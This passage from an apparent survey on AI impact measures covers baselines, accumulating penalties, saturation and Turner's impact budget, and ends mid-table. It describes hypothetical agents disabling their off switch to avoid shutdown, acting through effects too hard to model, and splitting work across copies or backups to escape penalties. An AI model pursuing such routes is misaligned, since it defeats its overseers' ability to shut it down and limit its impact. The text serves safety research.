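Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default depends on the question. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare giving it with giving no treatment. If a doctor neglects to treat someone, we should compare that with giving the treatment in the guidelines. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so doing nothing causes no harm, which is also how tort law treats the stranger beside the puddle.

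Richens and colleagues criticize the broader test of causation with an example. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think the officer only failed to benefit him, since the soldier would have died either way.

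Their own solution to pre-emption is to ignore selected causal paths. In the example of the two cars, they would ignore the effect of the first collision on whether the second happens. Beckers and colleagues reply that a modeller can adjust the result by choosing which paths to ignore. Both criticisms seem partly right, because the mathematics makes each verdict precise only after somebody has decided what the victim was entitled to or which effects are relevant.

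### Harm over a series of decisions

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply a similar idea to treatment that continues over time. They rank the possible actions beforehand, for example by severity, with surgery above chemotherapy and chemotherapy above milder medication. An action harms a patient if it turns out worse for them than a chosen lower-ranked reference action would have. The agent maximizes the outcome minus β times the probability of harm.

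Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. With β = 5 and one set of assumptions, the estimated harm rate fell from 0.268 to 0.081, while the outcome score fell from 6.06 to 5.11. These rates depend on how strongly a patient's results under two treatments are correlated. That correlation can't be determined from any data, so they tried three values. They report a harm rate of 0.268 for the ordinary agent at all three values, although their formula for it depends on the correlation, so it is hard to tell how much the assumed correlation matters.

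The penalty is one-sided because the order is fixed in advance. Choosing the reference medication never counts as harm, even for a patient whom surgery would have saved. The method also compares actions from the patient's current state, much as the stepwise inaction baseline does, and looks only at the immediate outcome. If a drug damages the liver months later, the later outcomes will be worse, but the harm penalty for prescribing it won't include the damage.

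### Expectations

In the tipping example, the default depends on what the waiter has reason to expect. Decision theory has a similar idea, the *reference point*, against which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) usually takes the reference point to be a person's present position, and argues that losses weigh more than equal gains. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) uses the person's recent expectations instead. A worker who expects a bonus of $5,000 and gets $3,000 has gained $3,000 relative to their present position but lost $2,000 relative to their expectations.

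Richens and colleagues' penalized utility also gives losses extra weight, counting each unit of harm 1 + λ times and each unit of benefit once. But their baseline is what the default action would have produced, regardless of what the person expected. Reference points describe how people react to outcomes, not what anyone owes them, so the worker may be disappointed even if the employer did nothing wrong.

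### Comparing legal baselines with an agent's

The table shows whether the girl's injury in the Scottish case would count as a deviation just after the collision if an AI agent had been driving the car. It covers an agent driving at 50 mph and a careful agent that could not have avoided hitting her. This comparison does not appear in the judgments or in the papers on impact measures.

| Baseline | Closest legal comparison | Agent at 50 mph | Careful agent |
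|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | temporal | counts | counts |
| Initial inaction (car never left home) | counterfactual | counts | counts |
| Stepwise inaction (no-op just before impact) | counterfactual | does not count | does not count |
| Safe driving policy | normative | counts | does not count |

Only the safe-policy baseline gives the same results as negligence law, and each of the other baselines differs from the law for a different reason. A court considers the victim's earlier position only after finding that the defendant caused the injury. The starting-state baseline doesn't test for causation, so it would also penalize the agent for an injury that another driver caused.

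The inaction baselines remove either all of the agent's conduct or all of its latest action, whereas a court removes only the careless part of the defendant's conduct. A court also has to reconstruct only one injury, after it has happened and with the help of witnesses, while an impact measure has to predict every change the agent might cause.

Tort law also distinguishes undoing a rescue from undoing a danger, which neither inaction baseline does. A man who pulls the girl out of a car's path and then pushes her back can't excuse himself by saying that the car would have hit her if he had stayed at home. Yet under section 39, a driver whose car breaks down on a bend has to deal with the danger he created. An agent that followed both rules would leave the rescued vase alone and close the front door behind it. The law can require both because it compares each act with what the person ought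 to have done at that moment, which can't be determined from a no-op.

A safe policy contains this information, but somebody has to supply it beforehand. The trial judge, by contrast, settled on 30 to 40 mph after hearing evidence about the road, the bus and the fading light.

The formal definitions of harm have a similar requirement. They need a utility function for the person affected to separate harmful changes from harmless ones, which the plain impact measures can't do.

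## Do many small effects add up in the penalty?

An agent can avoid every large side effect and still do great damage through small ones. Amodei and colleagues expected harmful side effects to multiply in complex environments, and hoped for methods that would prevent incidental harm or at least bound it. Whether an impact measure can do this depends on its baseline and on how it combines the penalties for separate actions.

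Suppose a robot works beside a forest of 100 trees. Its task doesn't require cutting any down, but each tree it cuts down saves it a little time, and it cuts down one per step for 100 steps. Nothing else changes the forest, and no trees grow back. The deviation is the fraction of the 100 trees that are standing in the baseline but not in the actual forest. The first four rows of the table give the total penalty before multiplying by β. The last row shows a rule that permits or forbids each step.

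| Rule | Felled gradually | Felled in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, penalties added up | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, but any step below 2% counts as zero | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same, but with each step's deviation squared | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Initial inaction baseline, penalty at every step | 50.5 | 1 to 100, depending on when |
| No step may take more than 1% of what is left | allowed, and 36.6% of the wood remains | forbidden |

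### Adding, ignoring and squaring

With the stepwise baseline, each felled tree counts once. At step 40, the baseline contains 61 trees, because the robot has already felled 39, and the real wood contains 60. The difference of one tree gives a penalty of 0.01. The baseline no longer includes the 39 earlier trees, but the robot was already penalized for each of them. Over a hundred steps, the penalties add up to 1.00, the same as for felling the whole wood at once.

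The robot may still fell every tree. If felling a tree saves it 0.2 points and β = 10, the penalty is 0.1 points per tree, so the robot gains a net 0.1 points from each one, including the last, and fells all 100. A linear penalty is the same for every tree, although people may mind losing the last ten much more than the first ten. Stopping the robot partway requires either a limit on the total or a penalty per tree that rises as the trees disappear.

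A per-step threshold removes even the fixed penalty. Each step takes 1% of the wood, which is below the 2% threshold, so the total penalty is 0. The threshold also gives the robot a reason to work slowly, since taking two trees per step would reach 2% and bring the total penalty to 1.00.

Naiff and Goel describe a similar tolerance, a level below which the agent should keep its impact. With a tolerance of 0.02, the robot reaches the limit with its second tree if the program compares the present wood with the wood at the start, but never reaches it if the program uses the wood one step earlier instead.

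Squaring has a similar effect to a threshold, because the square of a small number is much smaller still. If the robot spreads a total deviation D evenly over n steps, and the program raises each step's deviation to the power p, the sum is

n · (D/n)ᵖ = Dᵖ · n¹⁻ᵖ

For the wood, D = 1 and n = 100. The total penalty is 0.01 with p = 2 and 10 with p = 1/2, so many small steps are penalised less than one big step when p = 2 and more when p = 1/2. The total doesn't depend on n only when p = 1.

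A designer might still want to square losses, so that one disaster counts for more than many nuisances. Squaring the accumulated loss is safer than squaring the loss at each step. Once k trees are gone, the squared loss is (k/100)². The first tree adds 0.0001 and the hundredth adds 0.0199, so each tree adds more to the penalty than the one before, and the total is still 1.00. But the program then has to compare the wood with a fixed baseline, which brings back the incentives for interference or offsetting.

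### Penalties that depend on timing

With an initial inaction baseline, the program compares the wood with the same wood as it would be if the robot had never acted. The deviation is 0.01 after the first step, 0.02 after the second and 1.00 after the last. If the program penalizes the deviation at every step, the total is (1 + 2 + … + 100)/100 = 50.5, because it counts the first tree 100 times and the last tree only once.

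The total penalty therefore depends on when the robot does the damage and how long it runs. The penalty is 100 if the robot fells the whole wood in the first step but only 1 if it does so in the last, so it has a reason to wait. If the robot stays idle for another 100 steps after felling the last tree, it incurs a further penalty of 100. A value of β that suits a short task may be far too strict for a long one.

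The last rule in the table uses a *moving baseline*, which resets after each step so that earlier losses become part of what later ones are compared with. After n steps, the share of the wood that remains is 0.99ⁿ. Half is gone after 69 steps, and less than 10% is left after 230. No step ever breaks the rule. (These figures assume a very large wood, or a robot that can take part of a tree. In a wood of exactly 100 trees, the rule would stop the robot after one, because a whole tree is more than 1% of the remaining 99.)

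A moving baseline does not always make a rule weaker. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by what the agent could still attain if it did nothing, and that quantity shrinks as trees are felled. With one auxiliary goal for each tree, "keep this tree standing", felling the first tree adds a penalty of 1/100, the second 1/99 and the last 1. The total is 5.19, about five times the penalty for felling all the trees at once. The 1% rule is dangerous because it gives the robot a new allowance at every step, whereas the scaled penalty applies to every tree and increases as fewer are left.

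### Why splitting an action doesn't lower the total

The linear total of 1.00 is an instance of a general result. In 2018, Turner considered whether a penalty might be too lenient if designers divided the agent's activity into steps of the wrong length. He answered that, by the triangle inequality, using finer steps cannot lower the total.

The reasoning goes as follows. The agent carries out a plan of n actions, and T is some time at or after the end of the plan. Let wₖ be the world as it would be at time T if the agent carried out the first k actions and then did nothing. In w₀ the agent never acted, and in wₙ it completed the plan. The stepwise penalty for action k is the deviation between wₖ₋₁ and wₖ. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

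d(w₀, wₙ) ≤ d(w₀, w₁) + d(w₁, w₂) + … + d(wₙ₋₁, wₙ)

The left side is the deviation from never having acted, and the right side is the sum of the stepwise penalties. However the agent splits up its plan, the sum can't fall below the plan's overall effect. Grading the plan in blocks of ten actions skips nine of every ten intermediate points, which can't increase the sum.

The deviation measure has to satisfy the inequality, and the two main ones do. For attainable utility, the change in each goal's value from w₀ to w₂ is at most the change from w₀ to w₁ plus the change from w₁ to w₂. The same is true of relative reachability, which counts only losses. Squared deviations do not satisfy the inequality. Felling the whole wood gives 1, but felling it in two halves gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Deviations with a threshold also violate it. If the threshold is between 1% and 2%, two steps of 1% count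 as nothing, while one step of 2% counts in full.

The inequality sets a minimum for the total penalty but no maximum. A robot that carries a log back and forth adds to its total penalty with every trip, even though the log ends up where it began. Turner left open whether a penalty should depend on step length at all. An agent could avoid most of this dependence by evaluating the whole plan at once, but he noted that it would then be inconsistent over time, because it would evaluate the rest of the plan differently after carrying out part of it.

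### Looking only one step ahead

The derivation compares all the worlds at the same time T. Turner's 2018 proposal meets this condition because it compares them at the end of the plan. A simpler program compares the two worlds immediately after each action, so the guarantee can fail if the world changes by itself.

Suppose each felled tree exposes a neighbour to the wind, which blows the neighbour down three steps later. The robot fells 50 trees, the wind blows down the other 50, and the wood is gone. If the program compares the worlds one step ahead, each felling adds 0.01 to the penalty. The neighbour's later fall adds nothing, because by then it also happens in the baseline. The total penalty is 0.50 for a loss of 1.00. If the program instead compares the worlds after the neighbour has fallen, each felling adds 0.02 and the total is 1.00.

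The error arises because a one-step comparison measures a difference when it first appears. If the difference then stays the same or shrinks, the sum is still at least as large as the final deviation. The sum can be too small when something in the environment, such as wind or fire, enlarges the difference.

When differences shrink over time, the summed penalty can be far too large. If each felled tree grew back after ten steps, no more than ten trees would ever be missing, but the total penalty after 100 steps would still be 1.00. The car on a winding road is a more extreme case. If a measure that counts gains adds a penalty of 0.5 for each step that avoids a crash, the total for a ride of 1,000 steps is 500, although the ride changes almost nothing.

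Turner suggested treating the whole ride as a single action, in which the agent switches on a self-driving car. Krakovna replied that this makes it harder to work out which part of the ride caused the penalty. She added that the baseline effectively becomes a car that never set off, so the agent is again penalized for people's reactions to the car.

One-step comparisons can also undercount because attainable utility after a no-op includes what the agent could still achieve by acting later. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch in one of its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.99, disabling the switch at the first step makes this goal worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. After a no-op, the goal is still worth 99, because the agent could disable the switch at the second step.

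The penalty for disabling the switch straight away is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 100. Inaction rollouts fix this because one rollout then contains a running agent and the other contains an agent that is switched off.

### A charge for the final difference

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, treat accumulation directly. Their penalty charges the agent for the change in its distance from the baseline. Naiff and Goel give the charge at each step as

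γ · dₜ₊₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the deviation from the baseline at time t, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When the program discounts these charges and adds them up, everything cancels except the last deviation, and the total is γᵀ · d_T. Griffin and colleagues prove that the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, and report that it prevented side effects in several grid worlds while letting agents finish their tasks.

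Without discounting (γ = 1), each felled tree adds 0.01 to the penalty and felling the whole wood adds 1.00, regardless of the order, speed or length of the steps. Carrying a log away and back adds nothing overall, because the return trip subtracts what the outward trip added. Closing a door after opening it cancels the penalty in the same way. But if the baseline is initial inaction, so does breaking a vase after rescuing it. The plain stepwise sum never subtracts anything, so it avoids offsetting but overcounts round trips.

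Discounting weakens the penalty over long periods. If the wood is gone and nothing else changes, each further step has a penalty of (γ − 1) · d, which is negative and so gradually cancels the earlier penalty. With γ = 0.99, the total for the wood is 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.0001 after 1,000. A task reward shrinks by the same factor if it arrives at the end, but not if it arrives early. In a long task, an agent that earns its reward early can therefore do lasting damage with almost no total penalty.

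### When the penalty is already at its maximum

Small effects can also go uncounted because an earlier effect has already raised the penalty to its maximum. The unreachability measure has this fault with trees, as it does with vases. With a starting-state baseline, a robot that fells one tree in its first step incurs the maximum penalty of 1 at each of the 100 steps, so felling the other 99 trees adds nothing to the penalty.

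The act that raises the penalty to its maximum may be part of the task. An article published by the Future of Life Institute gives the example of making an omelette. Once the agent has broken the eggs, it can't get back to the starting state, so no further irreversible act adds to its penalty, even breaking every plate in the kitchen.

A stepwise baseline changes the incentive without removing the problem. The baseline now counts the trees the robot has already felled as gone, so each new tree adds another penalty of 1, and felling the wood gradually brings a total penalty of 100. But felling all the trees in one step brings a penalty of only 1. This gives the robot a reason to do its damage all at once, the opposite of the incentive a threshold gives it.

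Krakovna and colleagues tested for this saturation in their Box world. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point per move. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the short route that traps the box and 1 is the safe route.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
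| Attainable utility | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Unreachability was no better than no penalty, even at the best β tested. Both pushes receive the maximum penalty, so the agent chooses the one that takes fewer moves. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are identical. The experiment therefore compares only two distinct baselines, but it shows a clear difference between the deviation measures.

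A post about the same experiments, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, adds that a penalty stuck at its maximum is equivalent to a penalty for moving. It can make an agent finish sooner but not take more care to avoid side effects.

Relative reachability solves the problem in Box, which has one box. In the wood it works for only the first few trees. Each tree is either standing or felled, so the wood has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states (leaving out the robot's position). Felling a tree halves the number of states that the robot can still reach. After k trees, the undiscounted deviation from the starting state is

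d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ

The penalty is 0.5 after one tree, 0.75 after two and more than 0.999 after ten. The other 90 trees together add less than 0.001. A stepwise baseline gives the same figures, because the tree felled at step k then adds 1/2ᵏ to the penalty.

The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, as in the earlier example, but in practice it doesn't distinguish 20 from 100.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest two changes to the measure for other reasons, and only the first is likely to help here. It gives more weight to states that people value. The weights would need careful choice, because if people most value the states in which many trees stand, the first felling makes most of those states unreachable. The second change uses a set of representative states to save computation. Choosing them at random would make saturation worse, because out of 1,000 random states of the wood, only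 about one is still reachable after ten fellings. Soon afterwards none is, and the penalty is exactly at its maximum.

Attainable utility avoids this if there is one auxiliary goal per tree. Felling a tree then makes one goal in 100 unattainable and adds 0.01, the deviation used in the first table. But this result depends on the designer choosing a separate goal for each tree, and a designer who does that has already decided that trees matter.

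Small effects can also be spread across places. One penalty that Naiff and Goel build from Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables is the largest change in any single variable. Suppose there are 100 woods of 100 trees each, with one variable per wood for the share of its trees still standing. The largest change is 1 if a robot fells one whole wood, but only 0.01 if it fells the same number of trees by taking one from each wood. Summing the changes gives 1 in both cases.

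### Effects too small to model

Every act has some effect on everything. This is a problem for a designer who wants to count every effect, however small, because thresholds and maximums miss so much. *Low impact*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, whose articles on AI alignment are mostly by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a twitching thumb. The movement of its atoms slightly changes the gravitational pull on atoms on the other side of the galaxy.

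Every act affects everything at least slightly, so if impact is the number of things an act affects, every act has the maximum impact. The penalty is then the same whether a robot fells a tree or walks past it, and has no influence on what the robot does. Arbital warns that this problem might not show up in testing. An agent with a crude model of the world may predict that most acts leave most things unaffected, and so behave cautiously. If it later learns enough physics to predict that every act affects everything, the penalty stops working, possibly when the agent is already too capable to shut down.

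Measuring the size of each effect instead of counting the things affected avoids this failure. A program could add up how far each atom moves compared with a world where the agent does nothing. But *Worrying about the Vase*, a post that proposes a list of permitted changes instead, objects that random effects elsewhere in the universe would dominate the total. In an example from Armstrong that Naiff and Goel retell, an AI's actions put the Earth very slightly out of balance, and after a billion years the planets are in noticeably different places. If the penalty measured displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would add very little to it in comparison.

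Errors in prediction add up too. Suppose the robot fells nothing, but the program's estimate of the deviation at each step has a random error, typically about 0.01 in either direction. Because the penalty counts only the size of each difference, the errors don't cancel. If they follow a normal distribution, the average penalty is about 0.008 per step, or 0.8 after 100 steps, which is almost as much as the penalty for felling the entire wood.

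A 2% threshold would remove most of this noise, but it would also remove the effect of felling each tree, which is about as large as the error. A single comparison after 100 steps can separate the two. The felled wood then gives a deviation of 1.00, while the error is still about 0.01 if the program can predict an untouched wood that accurately so far ahead. It may be able to in a quiet wood, but predictions of what would have happened without the agent become unreliable much sooner in a busy city.

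The penalty also depends on what the agent can observe. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* argues that any method for real use must work in chaotic environments that the agent can only partly observe. Suppose the robot's camera measures the wood to the nearest 5%. If the program predicts each step's effect from the latest reading, it predicts that felling one tree will leave the reading unchanged, so the penalty is 0 at every step.

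If the program instead compares each new reading with the previous one, it finds no difference for the first two trees and a 5% drop at the third. Over 100 steps, 20 such drops add up to 1.00. A coarse measurement can therefore give the right total, as long as the program uses what the robot observed and not only what it predicted.

One response to chaotic effects is to penalize only those that the agent can foresee. A question raised on Arbital is whether the agent could then release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt. Suppose the poison will kill one random person in a city of a million. A threshold for each person would ignore the one-in-a-million rise in that person's risk, even though the risks across the city add up to one death.

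An agent might learn to prefer effects of this kind. Turner's post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* set out a rule for separating an agent's effects from other people's. In a discussion of the post, a commenter pointed out that the agent would incur no penalty for consequences that are too difficult to model, so it would have an incentive to act through them. The danger depends on how the penalty treats uncertainty. An agent can't aim at a result it can't predict at all, but it may predict a result well enough to aim at it when the prediction is still too uncertain for the penalty to count.

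### Several agents

The cases so far involve one program adding up one agent's effects. When several agents work together, each can have almost no impact by its own measure. Arbital credits Armstrong with an example in which two AIs share a task, and each will take over all of it if the other stops.

Suppose two robots each fell 50 of the wood's 100 trees, and if one stays idle, the other fells all 100. Each robot's program compares the real wood with the wood as it would be if that robot had done nothing. The wood is gone in both cases, so each robot has a deviation of 0, and neither is penalized for the destruction they cause together. A single agent could bring about the same situation by building a backup of itself.

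The triangle inequality doesn't prevent this, because the two comparisons don't form a chain from the untouched wood to the felled one. A chain would go from "neither robot acts" to "one acts", with a deviation of 1, and then to "both act", with a deviation of 0. The robot that comes first would then incur the whole penalty, although both did the same work.

The Shapley value, which Turner mentioned as a possible ingredient of a solution, averages each robot's penalty over the possible orders. Each robot comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives a penalty of 0.5 and the total is 1. But the program has to predict the result for every combination of active and idle robots, which means four combinations for two robots and more than a million for 20.

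The same difficulty can arise inside one machine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that each of a self-driving car's many components may cause side effects of a different kind and severity, and lists their combined impact as an open question. It suggests treating the components as cooperating agents. Effects can then cancel as well as accumulate, since one agent may be able to reverse what another has done. Adding up separate penalties for each component would count both the damage and the repair.

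## Can a budget limit an agent's total impact?

A penalty doesn't stop an agent from causing harm that earns more points than it loses, so the robot beside the wood of 100 trees fells them all if each tree earns it 0.02 points and adds only 0.01 to its penalty. If the designer replaces the penalty with a cap of 10% of the wood, the robot fells ten trees and stops, even though the eleventh would earn it as many points as the first.

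No fixed penalty per tree produces this result when the trees are all alike. If the penalty is less than 0.02 points, the robot fells every tree, and if it is more, the robot fells none. A fixed penalty can work when the trees differ. Suppose the most useful tree is worth 0.100 points, the next 0.099, and so on down to 0.001. A penalty of 0.0905 per tree then stops the robot after ten. But if the robot's time later becomes twice as valuable, it fells 55 trees under the same penalty, while a cap still stops it at ten.

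Every cap has an equivalent penalty that would hold the agent to the same limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) calculates this penalty for a program that chooses between controllers and must keep their average overshoot below a limit. With no limit, the overshoot is about 2.0 cm. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the equivalent penalty from 0.11 to 6.04, a factor of 55, although the loss on the program's main task rises only from 0.116 to 0.292. A designer who wanted a 0.5 cm limit would have had little chance of guessing that the penalty should be 6.04. A cap can also be impossible to meet. Even the most cautious choice of controllers overshoots by about 0.44 cm, so no policy can meet a stricter limit.

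### A budget measured in paperclips

Alexander Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility includes an impact budget. It works as follows:

1. The agent considers a plan. For each action in it, the program computes an impact, which is the change in attainable utility compared with a no-op, measured at the end of the plan.
2. A reference action sets the unit. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends a signal, and the impact of sending the signal counts as one unit.
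3. The designers choose a whole number N, the size of the budget in units.
4. The program adds up the impacts of the planned actions and of everything the agent has already done, divides by N units, and subtracts the result from the plan's utility. If the agent plans to do nothing from now on, the program subtracts nothing.
5. At the end of each *epoch*, a long period such as 100 years, the program clears the charges for past actions.

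The score of a plan that includes any action is therefore

u − (past impact + planned impact) / (N × unit)

and the score of doing nothing is just u.

This limits the total impact because u always lies between 0 and 1. A plan that brings the total above N units scores below 0, and doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent never chooses that plan. With N = 20, each unit of impact lowers the score by 0.05 points, and u can add at most 1 point. If utility had no upper limit, a large enough utility would outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

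The budget also discourages impact when the total is below the cap. An agent that can gain only 0.3 points over doing nothing will not let its total impact rise above 0.3N units.

The budget depends on the exemption for doing nothing. If the program penalized past actions whatever the agent did next, the penalty would lower the value of every option by the same amount and change no decision. Turner gives the example of a button that has an expected value of 0.5 and adds 0.1 to the penalty each time the agent presses it. Without penalties for past actions, an agent that keeps failing faces the same favourable bet each time and keeps pressing. With them, a fifth press would bring the total penalty to 0.5, which equals the expected gain, so the agent has no reason to continue after four failures.

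The unit also needs protection, because an agent could enlarge its own budget by making the paperclip seem more impactful. The program re-estimates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value so far. It also applies a penalty of 1.01 points, slightly more than the maximum utility, to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. If the estimate ever falls to zero, the program applies this penalty to every action, and the agent stops.

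### Paint and a closet

Turner works through a small example. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet. It can knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square, or enter the closet, which it can't leave. Its task is to get the square painted. The program tracks four goals with equal weight: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. The budget is N = 1 and the unit is 0.5.

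| Action | Goals that become unattainable | Impact | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | unpainted | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | painted, outside | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint and then does nothing. Entering the closet afterwards would add another 0.5 to the charges and bring the score to 0, whereas stopping scores 1.

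Painting the square, which is the task itself, uses half the budget. The budget covers wanted changes as well as side effects, so it has to be large enough for both. Its effect also depends on the unit used to measure impact. If making a paperclip had an impact of 0.2 instead of 0.5, painting would count as 1.25, more than the whole budget, and the agent would leave the bucket alone.

In another of Turner's examples, an agent is 95% sure that a person is about to switch it off. The program tracks three goals, one for standing in each of three squares, and the agent can achieve none of them once it is off. Disabling the switch has an impact of 0.95, which gives a charge of 1.9 with the same budget and unit. That is more than the 1 point the agent could earn, so it won't disable the switch, whatever its task. But with N = 2 the charge falls to 0.95, and the cap alone no longer rules out disabling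 the switch.

### What Turner proved

Turner proved that the agent can't reduce its total by undoing earlier effects. Every impact is a sum of absolute values, so each new action either adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Splitting an action into smaller steps doesn't lower the total either. The proof covers only offsetting after the fact, so an agent could still act in advance to reduce the measured impact of a later action, for example by arranging things so that people won't react to it.

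He suggested giving a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He expected this to work if the program evaluates small enough actions. The rule would also forbid some precautions. For example, shutting the front door does not bring an agent any closer to the store, so an agent going there would have to leave the door open.

He also proved that the agent's evaluation of a plan stays the same while it carries the plan out, if the unit stays constant. The proof subtracts the charges for past actions at every stage, so it covers a plan only while some action remains to be done. The exemption for doing nothing can still make the agent abandon a plan. Suppose the first step of a job raises utility from 0 to 0.5 at a charge of 0.4, and the second raises it to 0.9 at a charge of 0.1. At the start, the whole job scores 0.4, the first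 step alone 0.1 and doing nothing 0, so the agent begins. After the first step, finishing still scores 0.4 but stopping now scores 0.5, so the agent leaves the job half done.

*Conservative Agency*, the later paper by Turner and colleagues, kept the absolute change in attainable utility, the comparison with a no-op at each step, and the option of using a mild action as the unit. It dropped the epoch, the penalties for past actions, and N. This leaves only a penalty on the impact of each step, weighted by λ. In most of the paper's test worlds, the agent can earn only a single reward of 1, so a high enough λ still caps its total impact, but it does not cap the impact of an agent that earns a reward for every tree.

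The simpler version has the practical advantage that its reward depends only on the present state and action, as standard learning methods require, and Turner and colleagues could prove that ordinary Q-learning converges on it. They didn't need a budget to show that their agents avoided side effects in short episodes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the paper as its first chapter. In the introduction, Turner writes that he has a way to reduce an agent's impact but none that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

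### Keeping the balance in the state

Another branch of reinforcement learning has long dealt with cumulative limits. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman that Turner and colleagues cite, the program records reward and cost separately. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in this form:

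maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

Here c is the cost of an action and B is the budget. The agent can't exceed B, however large the reward.

The limit applies to the average, so individual runs can far exceed it. A robot that fells no trees on 90% of its runs and all 100 trees in a wood on the other 10% fells an average of ten per run, which satisfies a budget of ten. The 2026 paper notes more generally that a policy can meet such a budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. To address this, it sets a threshold for each action, which the program recalculates from the remaining budget and time.

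The simplest rule of this kind would limit each step's impact to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With a budget of ten trees over 100 steps, the robot could fell only a tenth of a tree at the first step. If it can fell only whole trees, it has to wait until ten steps remain, and can then fell one per step. A fixed per-step threshold allows the same loss at every step, but under this rule each tree felled reduces how much the robot may fell later.

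A stricter approach makes the remaining budget part of the state, so the agent can use it when choosing each action. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that the state needs only this one extra number. The robot needs to know where it is and how many trees it may still fell, but not when or how it felled the others. Once the remaining budget is zero, one more unit of damage counts as failure.

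*Saute RL* (2022) applies the idea to a wider range of costs. It subtracts each cost from the balance and requires the balance to stay at or above zero at every step, not just on average. The agent can learn to take more care as the balance runs down. The initial budget is just the starting balance, so a single policy can also work with budgets of different sizes.

This method can give later damage less weight, which is risky when the budget is meant to cap total damage. If each step of delay reduces the weight by 1%, the robot can wait 184 steps and then fell all 100 trees, one per step, on a budget of ten. To limit the number of felled trees, the designer has to count every tree in full, no matter when it falls.

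The same bookkeeping is now used for AI agents that work through several rounds of text and actions. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the program writes the initial and remaining budget into the text the agent receives. The trained agents adapted to budgets and environments they had not been trained on. Their budgets cover steps, calls to software tools or units of text, all of which a program can count exactly. Most of the training methods let the agent exceed its budget, sometimes with a penalty, so the agent learns to stay within the limit but is not forced to.

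These methods solve the accounting problem raised by Turner's penalties for past actions, but someone still has to supply the cost c. Turner and colleagues developed their measure because they could not assume that designers could specify every relevant constraint. An impact measure could fill this gap if each action's impact were used as its cost, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the measure.

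### Adding up privacy losses

*Differential privacy* offers a second model of how to add up many small effects, though Turner does not make this comparison. For example, a statistics office adds random noise to every answer it publishes from confidential records. A number ε limits what each answer can reveal about any one person. Including or removing that person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.11, so a single answer reveals very little.

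Suppose the office answers 100 queries at ε = 0.1. By simple addition the total is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. A more careful calculation, called advanced composition, gives a lower total for k queries:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The small number δ′ is roughly the probability that the lower limit fails. With δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05. The total is 5.85, which allows a factor of about 350.

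The total is lower because the noise makes some answers point towards a person's record and others away from it. These fluctuations partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of queries, and only the small average leak grows in proportion to that number.

An impact budget can rarely use this shortcut, because losses such as felled trees add up instead of cancelling. The shortcut works for random errors in the program's predictions. The errors that added about 0.8 to the robot's penalty over 100 steps would add up to only about 0.1 if the program kept their signs. Keeping the signs could therefore help distinguish a felled wood from a noisy measurement. But it would also let the agent offset a recorded loss with a change in the other direction, which Turner's absolute values prevent.

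### How large should the budget be?

Turner advises starting with a small budget N and raising it until the agent becomes useful. He accepted an objection that this invites designers to be greedy, and added that nobody knows what plans a budget of N + 1 allows until they try it. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same worry about lowering the scale of a penalty in small steps.

An example shows when the search is safe. Suppose a useful plan has an impact of 5 units, and a catastrophic plan has an impact of 50 units and the maximum utility of 1. The agent's only other option is to do nothing, and the designer raises N one unit at a time.

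| Rule | Useful plan worth 0.5 | Useful plan worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
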